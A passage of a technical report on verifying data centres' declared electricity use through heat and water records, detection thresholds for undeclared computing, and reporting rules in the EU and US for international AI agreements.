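A buyer who pays by the megawatt-hour has a reason to dispute a meter that reads high, which matters most when some of the facility's heat is missing. Suppose the operator in the first section's example says that the missing 30 MW warms a neighbour's greenhouses. At an assumed price of €20 per MWh, the greenhouse owner would owe about €430,000 a month. The owner is unlikely to pay that much for heat that never arrives, so a year of paid bills would be good evidence that the power hadn't gone to a second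 building.

The same incentive gives much less protection against an operator who understates power. If a site declares 100 MW, runs at 110 MW and sells the extra heat, the operator wants the heat meter to read low, and the buyer saves money when it does. The operator would give up about €144,000 a month in sales, which could be a small price for hiding 10 MW of computing.

The network's own accounts provide some check, because the heat it buys and produces must equal the heat its customers use plus pipe losses. But demand in the Espoo area averages about 228 MW, so a 10 MW discrepancy would be only about 4% of that, and uncertainty about pipe losses could easily hide it.

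The heat pump's electricity bill is a better check on an operator that understates its heat output, since it comes from a company with no stake in the heat sale. In the earlier example, the pump drew 6.7 MW to deliver 26.7 MW. If someone altered the heat meter to read 10% low, the pump's apparent coefficient of performance would fall from 4 to 3.6. An engineer could compare that with the manufacturer's data for the same water temperatures. Dirt in the heat exchangers would have a similar effect, so a low coefficient would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove fraud.

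A trustworthy record of server heat sets a lower bound on the site's power, as a cooling tower's water record does, regardless of the buyer's motives.

### When the buyer's record fails

The argument from opposed interests works only if the data centre and the heating company are separate parties. Heating companies run the heat pumps in Odense, Hamina and Espoo, and at Høje-Taastrup in Denmark. Microsoft's *Local datacenter helps heat thousands of Danish homes* describes the Høje-Taastrup pumps, which the heat company VEKS installed. If the data centre's owner also owned the heat plant, or used the heat in its own offices, it would control both sides of the bill.

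The two parties also need a price for the heat, so that a measurement error would cost one of them money. Google's *Our first offsite heat recovery project lands in Finland* says that the company gives the heat away. Haminan Energia, the town's energy company, still has reason to measure the heat it receives, if only to run its plant, but an error in either direction doesn't change what it pays for the heat. Free or nearly free heat may become common. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, said in June 2026 that data-centre operators were willing to hand over heat at no profit, but that suitable buyers were lacking.

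In summer, when the heating network has no demand, the operator sends the warm water to its own towers, dry coolers or the sea, and the buyer's meter correctly reads close to zero however much power the servers draw. If nobody meters this bypass, the operator can also use it in spring and autumn to keep heat sales steady while the load rises, much as the operator of a hybrid plant can move heat from wet to dry equipment.

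A heat plant's output does not prove that servers supplied the heat. Fortum built the Kirkkonummi plant so that it could make district heat without heat from servers, and both plants have done so since they started. A checker who attributed their output to Microsoft in the summer of 2026 would have credited the data centres with heat from outdoor air and electric boilers. In *The Hepokorpi Project*, the City of Espoo expects the data centre there to start operating only around 2027, and heat recovery to grow as Microsoft adds servers.

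### The energy reuse factor and the rules behind it

Operators measure reuse with the energy reuse factor (ERF), which is the energy a site sends elsewhere for reuse divided by the total energy it consumes. A site that uses 100 MW and sells 20 MW of server heat has an ERF of 0.20. Measuring the heat at the buyer's meter instead would raise the ERF to 0.27, so an operator could appear to reach 0.20 by selling only 15 MW of server heat.

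A declared ERF can't check declared power, for the same reason as a declared WUE.

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 sets a minimum ERF for new data centres. They must reuse at least 10% of their energy if they open from July 2026, 15% from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028. Mittelstand Cafe's *Energieverbrauchseffektivität von 1,2*, which summarises the law as it stood in October 2026, reports that the rule covers sites of 300 kilowatts or more and gives operators two years after opening to reach the 10%. A site that opened on the first day of the rule therefore has until mid-2028, so as of October 2026 the quota had not yet forced any operator to find a buyer for its heat.

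The government wants to loosen the rule before then. *Data centre update* (2026), by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, explains the bill that the cabinet adopted on 24 June. The percentages would stay the same, but heat that an operator uses in its own buildings would count. Sites connected to a heat network would be allowed to fall short of the quota, since the network may be too small to take the heat. Sites with no technically or economically viable connection would be exempt. Above 1 MW, the operator would have to show this with a cost-benefit analysis.

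The bill had its first reading on 24 September, according to the Bundestag's *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten* (2026), and experts at a committee hearing on 5 October disagreed about lowering the standards. In its October article *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, the German news site Netzpolitik expected parliament to pass the bill in November.

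Each change would reduce the number of sites with an outside heat buyer whose records an inspector could use. Gleiss Lutz writes that the exemption is meant particularly for large AI data centres, because places with enough grid capacity often have no suitable heat network. Even under the unamended quota, the buyer's meter at a 100 MW site that just met the 10% requirement would cover only 10 MW, and the other 90 MW would leave through the rest of the cooling plant.

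The Austrian province of Styria is drafting its own duty to reuse waste heat, with fines of up to €10,000, about what a 100 MW site pays for an hour of electricity at €100 per MWh. The draft exempts sites where reuse is not technically or economically feasible. WKO Steiermark's *Stellungnahme* (2026), the regional chamber of commerce's response, objects that the draft doesn't specify a payback period or a distance to the nearest customer.

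The European Commission has proposed an energy label for data centres that would also show their use of waste heat. *EU-Rechenzentren* (2026), a summary for German investors, reports that the first labels are due in August 2027. The Commission would generate them automatically from the European database, so they would show what operators had reported about their heat, with no check against a buyer's meter.

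## Who holds the water and heat records, and how independent are they?

A heat buyer's bills are useful evidence because someone other than the operator has money at stake in them. Most sites sell no heat, so a checker has to use records from the utilities that handle the site's water and the agencies that approve its buildings.

A record is independent of a declared power figure if it comes from a different instrument, the operator doesn't control that instrument, and the result wasn't calculated from the declaration or an assumption behind it. Records often meet only some of these conditions. An operator's electricity and water meters won't share a fault, but the operator could falsify both. A sewer company that bills a site for a fixed 25% of its water intake is an outside party, but its bill is based on the assumption that the towers run at four cycles of concentration.

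| Record | Who takes the reading | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Water utility's meter | The utility | Wells and rainwater bypass it |
| Reclaimed-water meter | Usually the utility that sells the water | Covers only that supply |
| Operator's own well | Usually the operator | The operator can under-report pumping |
| Sewer meter | The sewer utility, if it installs one | Some utilities estimate the flow from the water bill |
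| Discharge reports | The operator, under a government permit | The operator can falsify them, at legal risk |
| Cooling plant's control system | The operator | The operator can edit the logs |
| Building permit | Nobody | Gives the planned capacity, not the use |

### Water entering and leaving the site

The water utility's meter comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The utility bills from it and loses money if it reads low. American records are also easy to convert, because each million US gallons a day that a cooling tower takes in represents about 100 MW of heat, at the cycles of concentration and latent share in the worked example.

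Most US data centres buy their water from a utility. Han and colleagues put the municipal share at 94 to 100% for six large companies. They say private wells and river intakes are rare because they need environmental reviews and water rights. An operator who drilled a well to hide extra cooling would probably leave a record of applications, even if nobody else measured the pumping.

Sewer records can improve an estimate based on intake. The 8 million gallons a day reserved for the site in Lebanon, Indiana, implied 800 MW of heat from the cooling towers, but Han and colleagues report that the site also has 4 million gallons a day of wastewater capacity. If the site used both allocations in full, half the water would evaporate, enough to reject about 530 MW.

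Allocations are only upper limits, though, and an operator may request one for reasons other than cooling. Han and colleagues describe a developer in Wisconsin whose request for 1.2 million gallons a day was first reported to be for cooling. The developer later said it was for fire suppression. The request could correspond to 120 MW of heat rejected through cooling towers or to a fire system that hardly ever runs, and only meter readings could show which.

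A US site that drains its water into a river instead of a sewer needs a discharge permit, and usually has to file regular monitoring reports that the public can read. If a site cools with river water and returns it to the river, the reported flow and temperature may be enough to estimate the heat it rejects. The operator normally takes the measurements, but has to certify them to a regulator that can prosecute false reports.

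### Control systems and building permits

A cooling plant's control system holds the most detailed record, typically logging water temperatures, fan speeds and chiller loads every few minutes. A checker could use these logs to test a heat meter, as with the fan logs at a dry site, but the operator owns the sensors and the software. Filing regular copies in advance, as with the hourly power figures, would at least protect the old data from later changes.

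A building permit is less detailed but harder to change afterwards. The operator supplies the information, usually years before anyone questions the site's power, and a public agency keeps the file. An operator who wanted a misleading permit would have to plan the deception before construction, as Israel may have done with Dimona's cooling circuits. Even an honest permit, such as the one for Google's Omaha towers, does not record actual use.

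### What the public record contains

The largest recent collection of figures for individual sites comes from the Pacific Institute, a US water research group. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) lists annual water withdrawals for 65 data centres around the world in 2024 or 2025.

| Site | Average withdrawal, gallons a day | Tower heat this would represent |
|---|---|---|
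| Smallest | 270 | 27 kW |
| Median | 121,000 | 12 MW |
| Mean of all 65 | 436,000 | 44 MW |
| Largest | 3.9 million | 390 MW |

The last column applies the rule of 100 MW per million gallons. The lower values are implausible, since 27 kW wouldn't run a single modern AI rack. Cooley and Shimabuku attribute the range to differences in size, cooling technology, climate and possibly management. Their sources don't give the size of the sites or make clear whether a figure covers one building or a whole campus, and in many cases they also omit the type of cooling.

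Only 36 of the 65 sites have discharge figures. The median site among them consumed 74% of its water, which corresponds to just under four cycles of concentration, but the share ranged from 10 to 94%. Cooley and Shimabuku assumed 74% for the other 29. The figures come largely from Google's and Microsoft's own sustainability reports, so they are not an independent check on the operators' water use.

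### Average and peak withdrawal

Han and colleagues studied how much water capacity US data centres will need by 2030. They took energy and water figures from the 2024 reports of twelve companies. Five are very large operators, which together run about 86% of the computing load of all such operators. The other seven are colocation companies, which rent space to other firms, and they run about 22% of the colocation load. Han and colleagues had to estimate or assign the share of water consumed for seven of the twelve companies.

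Annual reports rarely give the highest daily withdrawal, so Han and colleagues looked for it in government records, utility data and planning documents. They found that a data centre often withdraws 6 times as much water on its peak day as on an average day, and sometimes more than 10 times as much. If water use per kilowatt-hour stays at its 2024 level, US data centres would withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030, an average of 220 to 410 million a day. But to meet the peaks, utilities would need to add 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of capacity between 2024 and 2030, compared with the roughly 1,000 million gallons a day that New York City uses.

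The difference between average and peak water use matters as much to a checker as to a water utility. Suppose a site rejects 100 MW of heat all year and withdraws a million gallons on its hottest day, but uses dry coolers in mild weather, so its peak daily withdrawal is six times its average. A checker using the annual total would estimate only 17 MW. Checkers therefore need daily readings from periods when the whole site is using evaporative cooling.

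Peak capacity is also only a rough guide to power. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of computing with evaporative cooling generally needs a peak allocation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day, and possibly more than 5 million in hot climates. Even excluding hot climates, an allocation of one million gallons a day could serve 40 to 200 MW.

### What European operators must report

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators to report to the European database, and reports are due by 15 May each year. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, the reports cover the previous year's total energy, IT energy, backup generation, water intake and reused heat, among other things. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, according to *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026), an article in the Greek technology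 outlet InfoCom.

These figures are yearly totals and don't include drained water, so nobody can calculate evaporation from them. Operators report the average temperature of their waste heat but not the flow, so nobody can calculate the heat either. The operator takes every reading, and the regulation doesn't require an outside auditor. It does require operators to keep a record of their meters and measurement points for at least ten years, which would help an inspector work out later what each reading covered.

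The Commission can see every site's data, and each member state can see the data for its own territory. Landmark Chambers, a British barristers' firm, explains that the public gets only national and EU totals and averages, and can't use environmental information law to request a single site's figures.

The data are also far from complete. In the first round, about 770 sites reported, or 36% of those eligible, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. No country could fully account for the number of data centres within its borders (Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'*). In the Netherlands, Uptime Institute (2025), a data-centre advisory firm, found that 27% of reporting sites gave no figures for total or IT energy. Those sites made up 48% of the reported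 floor space, so the gaps tended to be at larger sites.

Of 186 large Dutch data centers, 44 have public electricity figures of their own and 47 have public water figures, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*, an account of an investigation by the journalism group Lighthouse Reports.

On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed the energy label for individual sites, which would soon give the public slightly more information. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have two months to reject it. Each label would show a site's PUE and WUE with grades from A to G, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). InfoCom notes that the label would not show total electricity use.

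An outsider could sometimes work out a site's declared IT energy from its water records. If a utility's records show that a site took in 1.38 million cubic metres in a year, and its label gives a WUE of 1.98 litres per kilowatt-hour, the operator must have declared about 700 GWh of IT energy, or an average of 80 MW. Because WUE is calculated from the declared IT energy, this can't show whether the declaration is true, but it gives the outsider a figure to test. The proposal would also move the IT energy measurement closer to the equipment, so a site's declared IT energy could fall slightly without any change in its servers.

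### What American operators must report

The United States has no equivalent database. In March 2026, the federal Energy Information Administration announced voluntary pilot surveys for Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia–Washington, DC, area (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one site.

In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA (2026) said the pilots would cover annual electricity use, on-site generation, PUE and cooling systems, though each site would get only some of the questions. The agency planned to finish a second round in at least three more states by the end of September and then develop a mandatory survey. The questions about on-site generation are the most useful for a heat balance, because undeclared generators are a likely cause of excess heat.

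In *Information is Power* (2026), the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require separate figures for computing equipment and cooling. The cooling figure would let a checker estimate how much heat the chillers remove. TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* cites the Federation of American Scientists' argument that the government should track water as well.

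A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users to tell their utility about on-site backup generators. Under a Minnesota law passed the same year, state officials review the water plans of data centres that would use more than 100 million gallons a year, equivalent to about 27 MW of heat rejected through cooling towers. California's legislature passed a bill that would have made data centre operators report their water use to their supplier, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, citing its possible effects on businesses and consumers.

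### Disputes over confidentiality

US local governments often sign confidentiality agreements with data-centre developers, and some states exempt individual customers' utility bills from public-records laws. In 2021, for example, *The Oregonian* asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centres there used. The city treated the figures as a trade secret, and sued to keep them private after the local district attorney ordered their release. It dropped the case in December 2022 and disclosed that Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total.

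Towers rejecting 97 MW all year would take in roughly that much water. The estimate is crude, but it helps explain the secrecy, since a competitor could gauge a site's size from its water bill. Residents had reason to want the same number because they share the water supply.

The EU dispute is over a legal clause that makes data on individual sites confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, report that Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope proposed the same wording for the clause, and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told them the clause might breach EU transparency rules, and some thought it violated the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. In May, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove it, according to Joyner and Schmidt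 (2026), in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

Operators argue that the data reveal confidential business information. DIGITALEUROPE (2024) also recommended that the authorities erase reported data within two years to reduce the risk of disclosure. Microsoft told Schmidt and Joyner that it supported more transparency as long as confidential business information stayed protected. People close to the Commission told them that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection.

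For checking power, whether the data are kept from the public matters less than who can see them and how long they are kept. The IAEA also keeps much of its information about nuclear sites confidential, and its inspectors can still use it. Erasing the data after two years would do more harm, because a checker who obtained new evidence in the third year would have no official declaration to compare it with.

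### Records a checker can get without the operator's consent

A government could order a water or sewer utility to hand over its readings, and could also check its own files of building permits, discharge reports and well applications. A journalist or researcher would depend on public-records law and might wait more than a year, as The Oregonian did.

An EU government can already do an inexpensive check by comparing the water intake an operator reported to the European database with the volume the utility billed. A large gap that wells or reclaimed water don't explain would cast doubt on the operator's other figures, including its reported energy use.

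Utility records could support an estimate of power at a site that sends all its heat to cooling towers and buys all its water. Subtracting the sewer meter's reading from the water meter's gives the evaporation, and local weather data give the latent share, the fraction of heat removed by evaporation. If each meter is accurate to 2% and the latent share to 5%, the combined error is about 6%, no worse than with an on-site conductivity sensor. The checker would need daily readings, but many utilities bill monthly.

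None of this works at a site with dry cooling, where outside records give at most the planned cooling capacity. To measure the site's heat output, the checker would need the control system's logs or a heat meter on the cooling loop, and either would require the operator's cooperation or a legal right of entry.

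## How large a false declaration could the heat balance expose?

Even when the operator is honest, the measured heat won't exactly match the declared electricity use, because every instrument has some error. A checker has to know how large a gap those errors alone could produce before treating one as evidence against the operator.

### The test

The checker subtracts one figure from the other for the same period:

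*difference = declared electricity − measured heat*

The heat figure needs an allowance for equipment that releases heat outside the metered loops, such as tower fans and outdoor transformers. The difference is negative when there is excess heat and positive when heat is missing.

The standard error of the difference is roughly how far it tends to stray from zero when the declaration is true. If the electricity and heat errors are independent:

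*standard error = √(electricity error² + heat error²)*

The checker then chooses an alarm level. If the errors follow a bell curve, an alarm set at a difference of 1.645 standard errors in one direction will go off for an honest site 5% of the time. A false declaration that creates a true gap of 1.645 standard errors would set off the alarm half the time, because errors are as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the true gap has to be another 1.645 standard errors wider, so the detection threshold is about 3.3 standard errors.

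A checker who looks for both excess and missing heat, and wants no more than 5% false alarms in total, has to raise the alarm level to 1.96 standard errors, which increases the detection threshold to 3.6 standard errors. Checking in only one direction with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would increase the detection threshold to 4.7 standard errors.

### Three kinds of evidence for a declared 100 MW

The table gives a plausible error budget for a month of readings in the best case, a site with a heat meter on every cooling loop. The 1.4% in the first row comes from the earlier example, in which the water warms by 10 K. The other figures are assumptions.

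| Source of error | Size at 100 MW |
|---|---|
| Flow meters and thermometers | 1.4 MW |
| Fans and transformers outside the loops (4 MW, estimated to within a quarter) | 1.0 MW |
| Small coolers without meters, such as those for offices | 0.8 MW |
| Glycol content and water density | 0.5 MW |
| Heat stored in tanks and the building | 0.2 MW |
| **All heat errors combined** | **2.0 MW** |
| Declared electricity | 0.5 MW |
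| **Standard error of the difference** | **2.1 MW** |

The alarm would go off at a gap of 3.4 MW, and the detection threshold is 6.8 MW, or about 7 MW.

A checker who has only water records can detect only much larger false declarations. The earlier example, with good instruments, had an error of 5.6%, which gives a threshold of about 18 MW. With monthly bills and a rough idea of the cycles of concentration, an error of 10% seems more realistic, which raises the threshold to about 33 MW. That figure assumes a fixed error of 10 MW, but a percentage error grows with the heat. Allowing for this, the site's true power would have to be about 39 MW above the declaration, or 28 MW below it, for the same chance of detection.

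When cooling capacity is estimated from equipment counts, the error is proportional to the capacity. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, one standard error is a factor of 1.3, and 3.3 standard errors are a factor of about 2.4. A checker could therefore reliably expose a declaration of 100 MW as false only if the site's equipment could remove less than about 42 MW of heat. In the dispute over Colossus 2, the claimed gigawatt was 2.9 times the estimated cooling capacity, a gap of about four standard errors.

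Even a 2.4-fold mismatch may not prove that a declaration is false, because the extra cooling capacity could be spare, as it may be at Google's Omaha building.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a draw of about 130 MW per 100,000 H100s. At that rate, these thresholds convert into chips as follows.

| Evidence | Assumed error | Detection threshold | H100s with the same draw |
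|---|---|---|---|
| Heat meters on every loop | 2% in heat, 0.5% in electricity | 7 MW | 5,200 |
| Water records alone | 10% in heat, 0.5% in electricity | 33 MW | 25,000 |
| Equipment count | 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4 | 137 MW | 105,000 |

The 130 MW figure comes from a data sheet for Nvidia's servers, so it leaves out cooling. If a fifth of the undeclared power went to cooling and other overhead, the number of chips in the first row would fall to about 4,200.

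Using water records as well as heat meters would hardly improve the accuracy. If the heat meters have a 2% error and the water records have an independent 10% error, the best weighted average of the two has an error of 1.96%. The water records would mainly guard against tampering.

### How much computing fits under the threshold

Whether 7 MW is good enough depends on the rule the checker is enforcing. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposed AI agreements. Four of these proposals would ban training runs above a set number of operations (10²⁴ in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two).

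An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for AI training. If 5,200 of them ran at half that speed, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in four and a half days, 10²⁵ in about six weeks and 10²⁷ in 12 years. Metered heat at a 100 MW site could therefore help to enforce the loosest limit, 10²⁷, but would be no use for the strictest, 10²⁴.

The threshold grows with the size of the site, because most of the errors are percentages. At 1,000 MW, roughly the size of the largest AI sites, the same instruments would have a threshold of 68 MW. That much power could run 52,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 15 months. One of the proposals also calls for monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly 1/300 of the threshold at a 100 MW site.

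More efficient chips make the problem worse. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, chips two years newer than the H100 would do about 2.6 times as much computing within the same 7 MW.

### Why a longer measurement only helps up to a point

Averaging over many days shrinks errors that vary, such as those from turbulence in the pipes or from readings taken while the load was changing, but not a constant error, or bias, such as the thermometer offset described earlier.

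In the next table, the heat reading has a random error of 3% each day and a constant bias of 1.9%, both assumed. The declared electricity has a constant error of 0.5%.

| Length of measurement | Standard error | Detection threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.6 MW | 11.8 MW |
| 30 days | 2.0 MW | 6.7 MW |
| 1 year | 2.0 MW | 6.5 MW |

The first month of averaging nearly halves the threshold, and the next eleven lower it by only 0.2 MW. A long average can also dilute a short violation. An undeclared 20 MW load that runs for one week in four adds only 5 MW to the four-week average, which is below the threshold, but it would be clear in a weekly average. The checker should therefore test both short and long periods.

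Bias could also make an honest site set off the alarm every month, so twelve alarms in a row may all come from the same error.

Comparing the site with its own past removes much of the bias. If a meter reads 2% low this month and also read 2% low last year, the error cancels out. The comparison still contains the random error in both periods and any change in the instruments between them. If the random error of each monthly average is about 0.55% and the instruments drift by 0.5%, the standard error of the change is about 0.9 MW, and the threshold falls to roughly 3 MW, or 2,300 H100s.

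This comparison works only if the operator had no undeclared load when the checker recorded the baseline. Otherwise, the baseline would include that load and the comparison would not reveal it. The safest time to record a baseline is before the servers arrive, while load banks are heating the cooling system by a known amount. The checker could then repeat the comparison during scheduled maintenance, when large parts of the site are off.

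The baseline also has to cover all the conditions in which the site normally runs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows how an incomplete baseline can fail. It reports 23.4 hours of measurements of the current an AI chip drew while idling, answering requests or training. A model fitted only to the permitted activities, idling and answering requests, flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of forbidden training. But when the data used to fit it left out idling, the model raised an alarm during 99.97% of the declared idle time. A heat baseline recorded only in winter could likewise produce false alarms in summer.

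### When there is too much heat

Excess heat can come from undeclared generators or from a cable that bypasses the meter. The 40 MW of undeclared generation in the first section's example is almost six times the threshold for metered loops.

A gap close to the threshold needs other evidence, and fuel use is a good source. A generator that delivers 7 MW at 40% efficiency burns 17.5 MW of fuel. That is about 40,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day, or 42,000 litres of diesel, roughly one large road tanker's load. Gas bills, delivery records or a camera at the gate could show whether the site uses that much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators.

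A facility that uses turbine exhaust to drive a chiller can reject more heat than its declaration accounts for, even if it has declared all its electricity. A 20 MW turbine with an efficiency of 40% gives off 30 MW of waste heat. If half of that drives an absorption chiller, the chiller adds 15 MW to the cooling loop, more than twice the threshold. The checker would have to meter the heat that enters the chiller from the exhaust and subtract it.

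### When there is too little heat

The missing 30 MW in the first section's example is more than four times the detection threshold for metered loops and just above the 28 MW threshold for water records.

Heat loss through the building can't explain a gap of that size. A hall with 30,000 square metres of roof and walls, ordinary insulation and air 20 °C warmer than outdoors loses about 0.2 MW. A checker should instead look for a pipe that carries heat to a customer, or a hall that has its own coolers.

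The check fails if the operator replaces computing with a dummy load, such as electric heaters. An operator might move servers to an undeclared site with its own power supply, then run heaters in the declared halls to keep their power draw from falling. The heaters also turn electricity into heat, so the heat rejected would still match the metered power. Running 30 MW of heaters would cost about €26 million a year at €100 per MWh, but a government that wanted to hide a project might pay that. To expose the substitution, inspectors would have to count the servers or check that they had done the declared work.

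### Ruling out innocent causes

Several ordinary conditions can create a gap larger than the alarm level. The checker can test for most of them without accusing anyone.

| Innocent cause | Direction of the gap | How to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Battery or chilled-water tank | Either | Measure for longer |
| Turbine exhaust feeding a chiller | Excess heat | Meter the heat that enters the chiller |
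| Heat pump running on the buyer's electricity | Excess heat, if measured at the buyer | Meter the pipe before the heat pump |
| Heat sold or used in other buildings | Missing heat | Meter that pipe |
| Hall with coolers of its own | Missing heat | Walk the site with the piping drawings |
| Faulty thermometer or flow meter | Either | Compare with a second instrument of a different kind |

Measuring for longer also reduces the error from heat storage. The 10,000 cubic metre tank from the first section could shift one day's average by 4.8 MW but would hardly change a month's. Sensor faults don't average out, and if one thermometer drifts by about a third of a degree on a loop that warms by 10 K, that is enough to set off the alarm.

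An alarm is also weaker evidence than a 5% false alarm rate suggests, because most operators are presumably honest. If a checker tested 1,000 sites and 20 of them had false declarations right at the threshold, the alarm would go off at 19 of those 20 but also at about 49 of the 980 honest sites, so only 28% of the alarms would be real. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce only about one false alarm, but it would raise the threshold from 7 to 10 MW. A sensible policy might use the lower alarm level to decide where to send inspectors and require the higher one before making an accusation.

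### What no heat measurement can distinguish

Even a perfect heat balance would confirm only how much electricity a site used, because a chip turns each joule into the same amount of heat whether its work is permitted or forbidden. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

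It can't show how many operations the chips did either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a power meter could miss even if it made no errors at all. They divided the energy a chip uses into three parts:

*energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead*

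The meter shows only the total, so the checker has to accept any total that the declared work could have produced. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, one operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and partly on the data. Even among operations in one common format, the energy varied by a factor of two. If the declared work happened to use little energy, the rest of the total could have powered something else.

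From these ranges, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, even a perfect meter and proof that the declared work ran in its declared format couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because they measured capacity in the declared format, and hidden work might use a faster one. Possibly no real workload can reach this limit, but in an experiment they matched the energy of an honest run while doing hidden work equal to 0.41 times capacity.

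Random noise in the meter averages away over time, but uncertainty about the energy per operation doesn't. That uncertainty acts like bias in a heat meter, but it is far larger than the 2% assumed for metered loops. Re-running the declared work on the checker's own chips would cut the worst case from 1.16 to 0.34, but only if the checker knew the clock speed of the monitored chips, and no method for that is ready to use. Assuming that each hidden operation used at least as much energy as in two AI workloads the team measured would lower the worst case to 0.071. Ruling out the very low overhead of a chip that hasn't started work would bring it to 0.059. All these numbers come from one type of chip, and Kimpson and colleagues haven't extended the calculation to a whole facility. Measuring the heat leaving a site is an indirect way to measure the same energy, so it can't do better than their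 perfect meter.

A fast electricity meter can at least give some information about the type of work. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results between chips, and power falls during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method that follows the cycle even when its speed drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with 1% false alarms. Against the most effective disguise they tried, it still detected at least 87% of runs over a day. In small experiments, that disguise nearly doubled or more than tripled the computing needed for training.

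The method needs at least two readings a second, and a heat meter on a cooling loop can't give useful readings that fast. If a 100 MW site's power drops by 30 MW for half a second, the missing energy is 15 megajoules. Spread through a loop with 2,000 cubic metres of water, that would change the temperature by about 0.002 °C, far below the 0.1 °C error assumed for the thermometers. Even with a fast meter, other work with a similar rhythm can trigger the method, because it detects a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues tested it only on simulated power data.

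### Heat and power in proposals for AI agreements

Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly use heat to find undeclared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends infrared imaging to find concealed data centres and energy monitoring to find unauthorised ones, and adds that detecting smaller violations may require more precise energy measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that infrared satellites could recognise a working data centre because its temperature may stay within a narrow range all day.

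Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, six include satellite surveillance to detect hidden capacity and five include monitoring power consumption. Their own recommendations for declared sites include inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-running some of the declared work. Their tables have no category for comparing a site's heat with its electricity.

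*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a related check called power accounting. An inspector uses the number and type of a site's declared chips to estimate how much power it should draw, then compares that with its actual draw to look for undeclared chips. This is difficult if the site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers. Heat measurements could replace the electricity meter in this comparison, but the chips' expected draw would still be uncertain.

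The same document proposes cooling information, power draw or thermal imaging as evidence that an operator has switched chips off. This is probably the easiest claim to check by heat, because the heat should fall almost to zero. If the pumps keep running at full flow, a 0.1 K error between the thermometers amounts to 1 MW at the 100 MW site, so the checker could rule out more than about 3.3 MW of running equipment, or 2,500 H100s. The checker could probably also tell unplugged chips from idle ones. In tests by Kimpson and colleagues, an A100 with no declared work still drew 63 to 96 watts, so 100,000 idle ones would give off 6 to 10 MW.

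A footnote in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* comes closest to describing a heat balance. It suggests that inspectors could do a "sanity check" on metered power by looking at cooling infrastructure, electrical infrastructure and heat emissions, but it doesn't give a method, an expected error or a threshold for raising an alarm. The paper's main proposal is to measure electricity close to the chips, because a meter for the whole site also counts cooling and other equipment, whose share the checker then has to estimate. A heat meter has the same disadvantage.

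The late-2026 papers by Kimpson, Baker and Graham don't use a heat balance either. Their paper on covert computing mentions a thermal camera beside the rack as a possible sensor, but it studies only electric power and leaves the other signals to future work.

The thresholds calculated here also need testing against real sites, but the data are scarce. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* notes that AI data centres rarely publish measurements of cooling electricity use that can be matched in time with other readings. A single operator could fill much of this gap by publishing a year of hourly readings from its electricity meters and cooling-loop heat meters.
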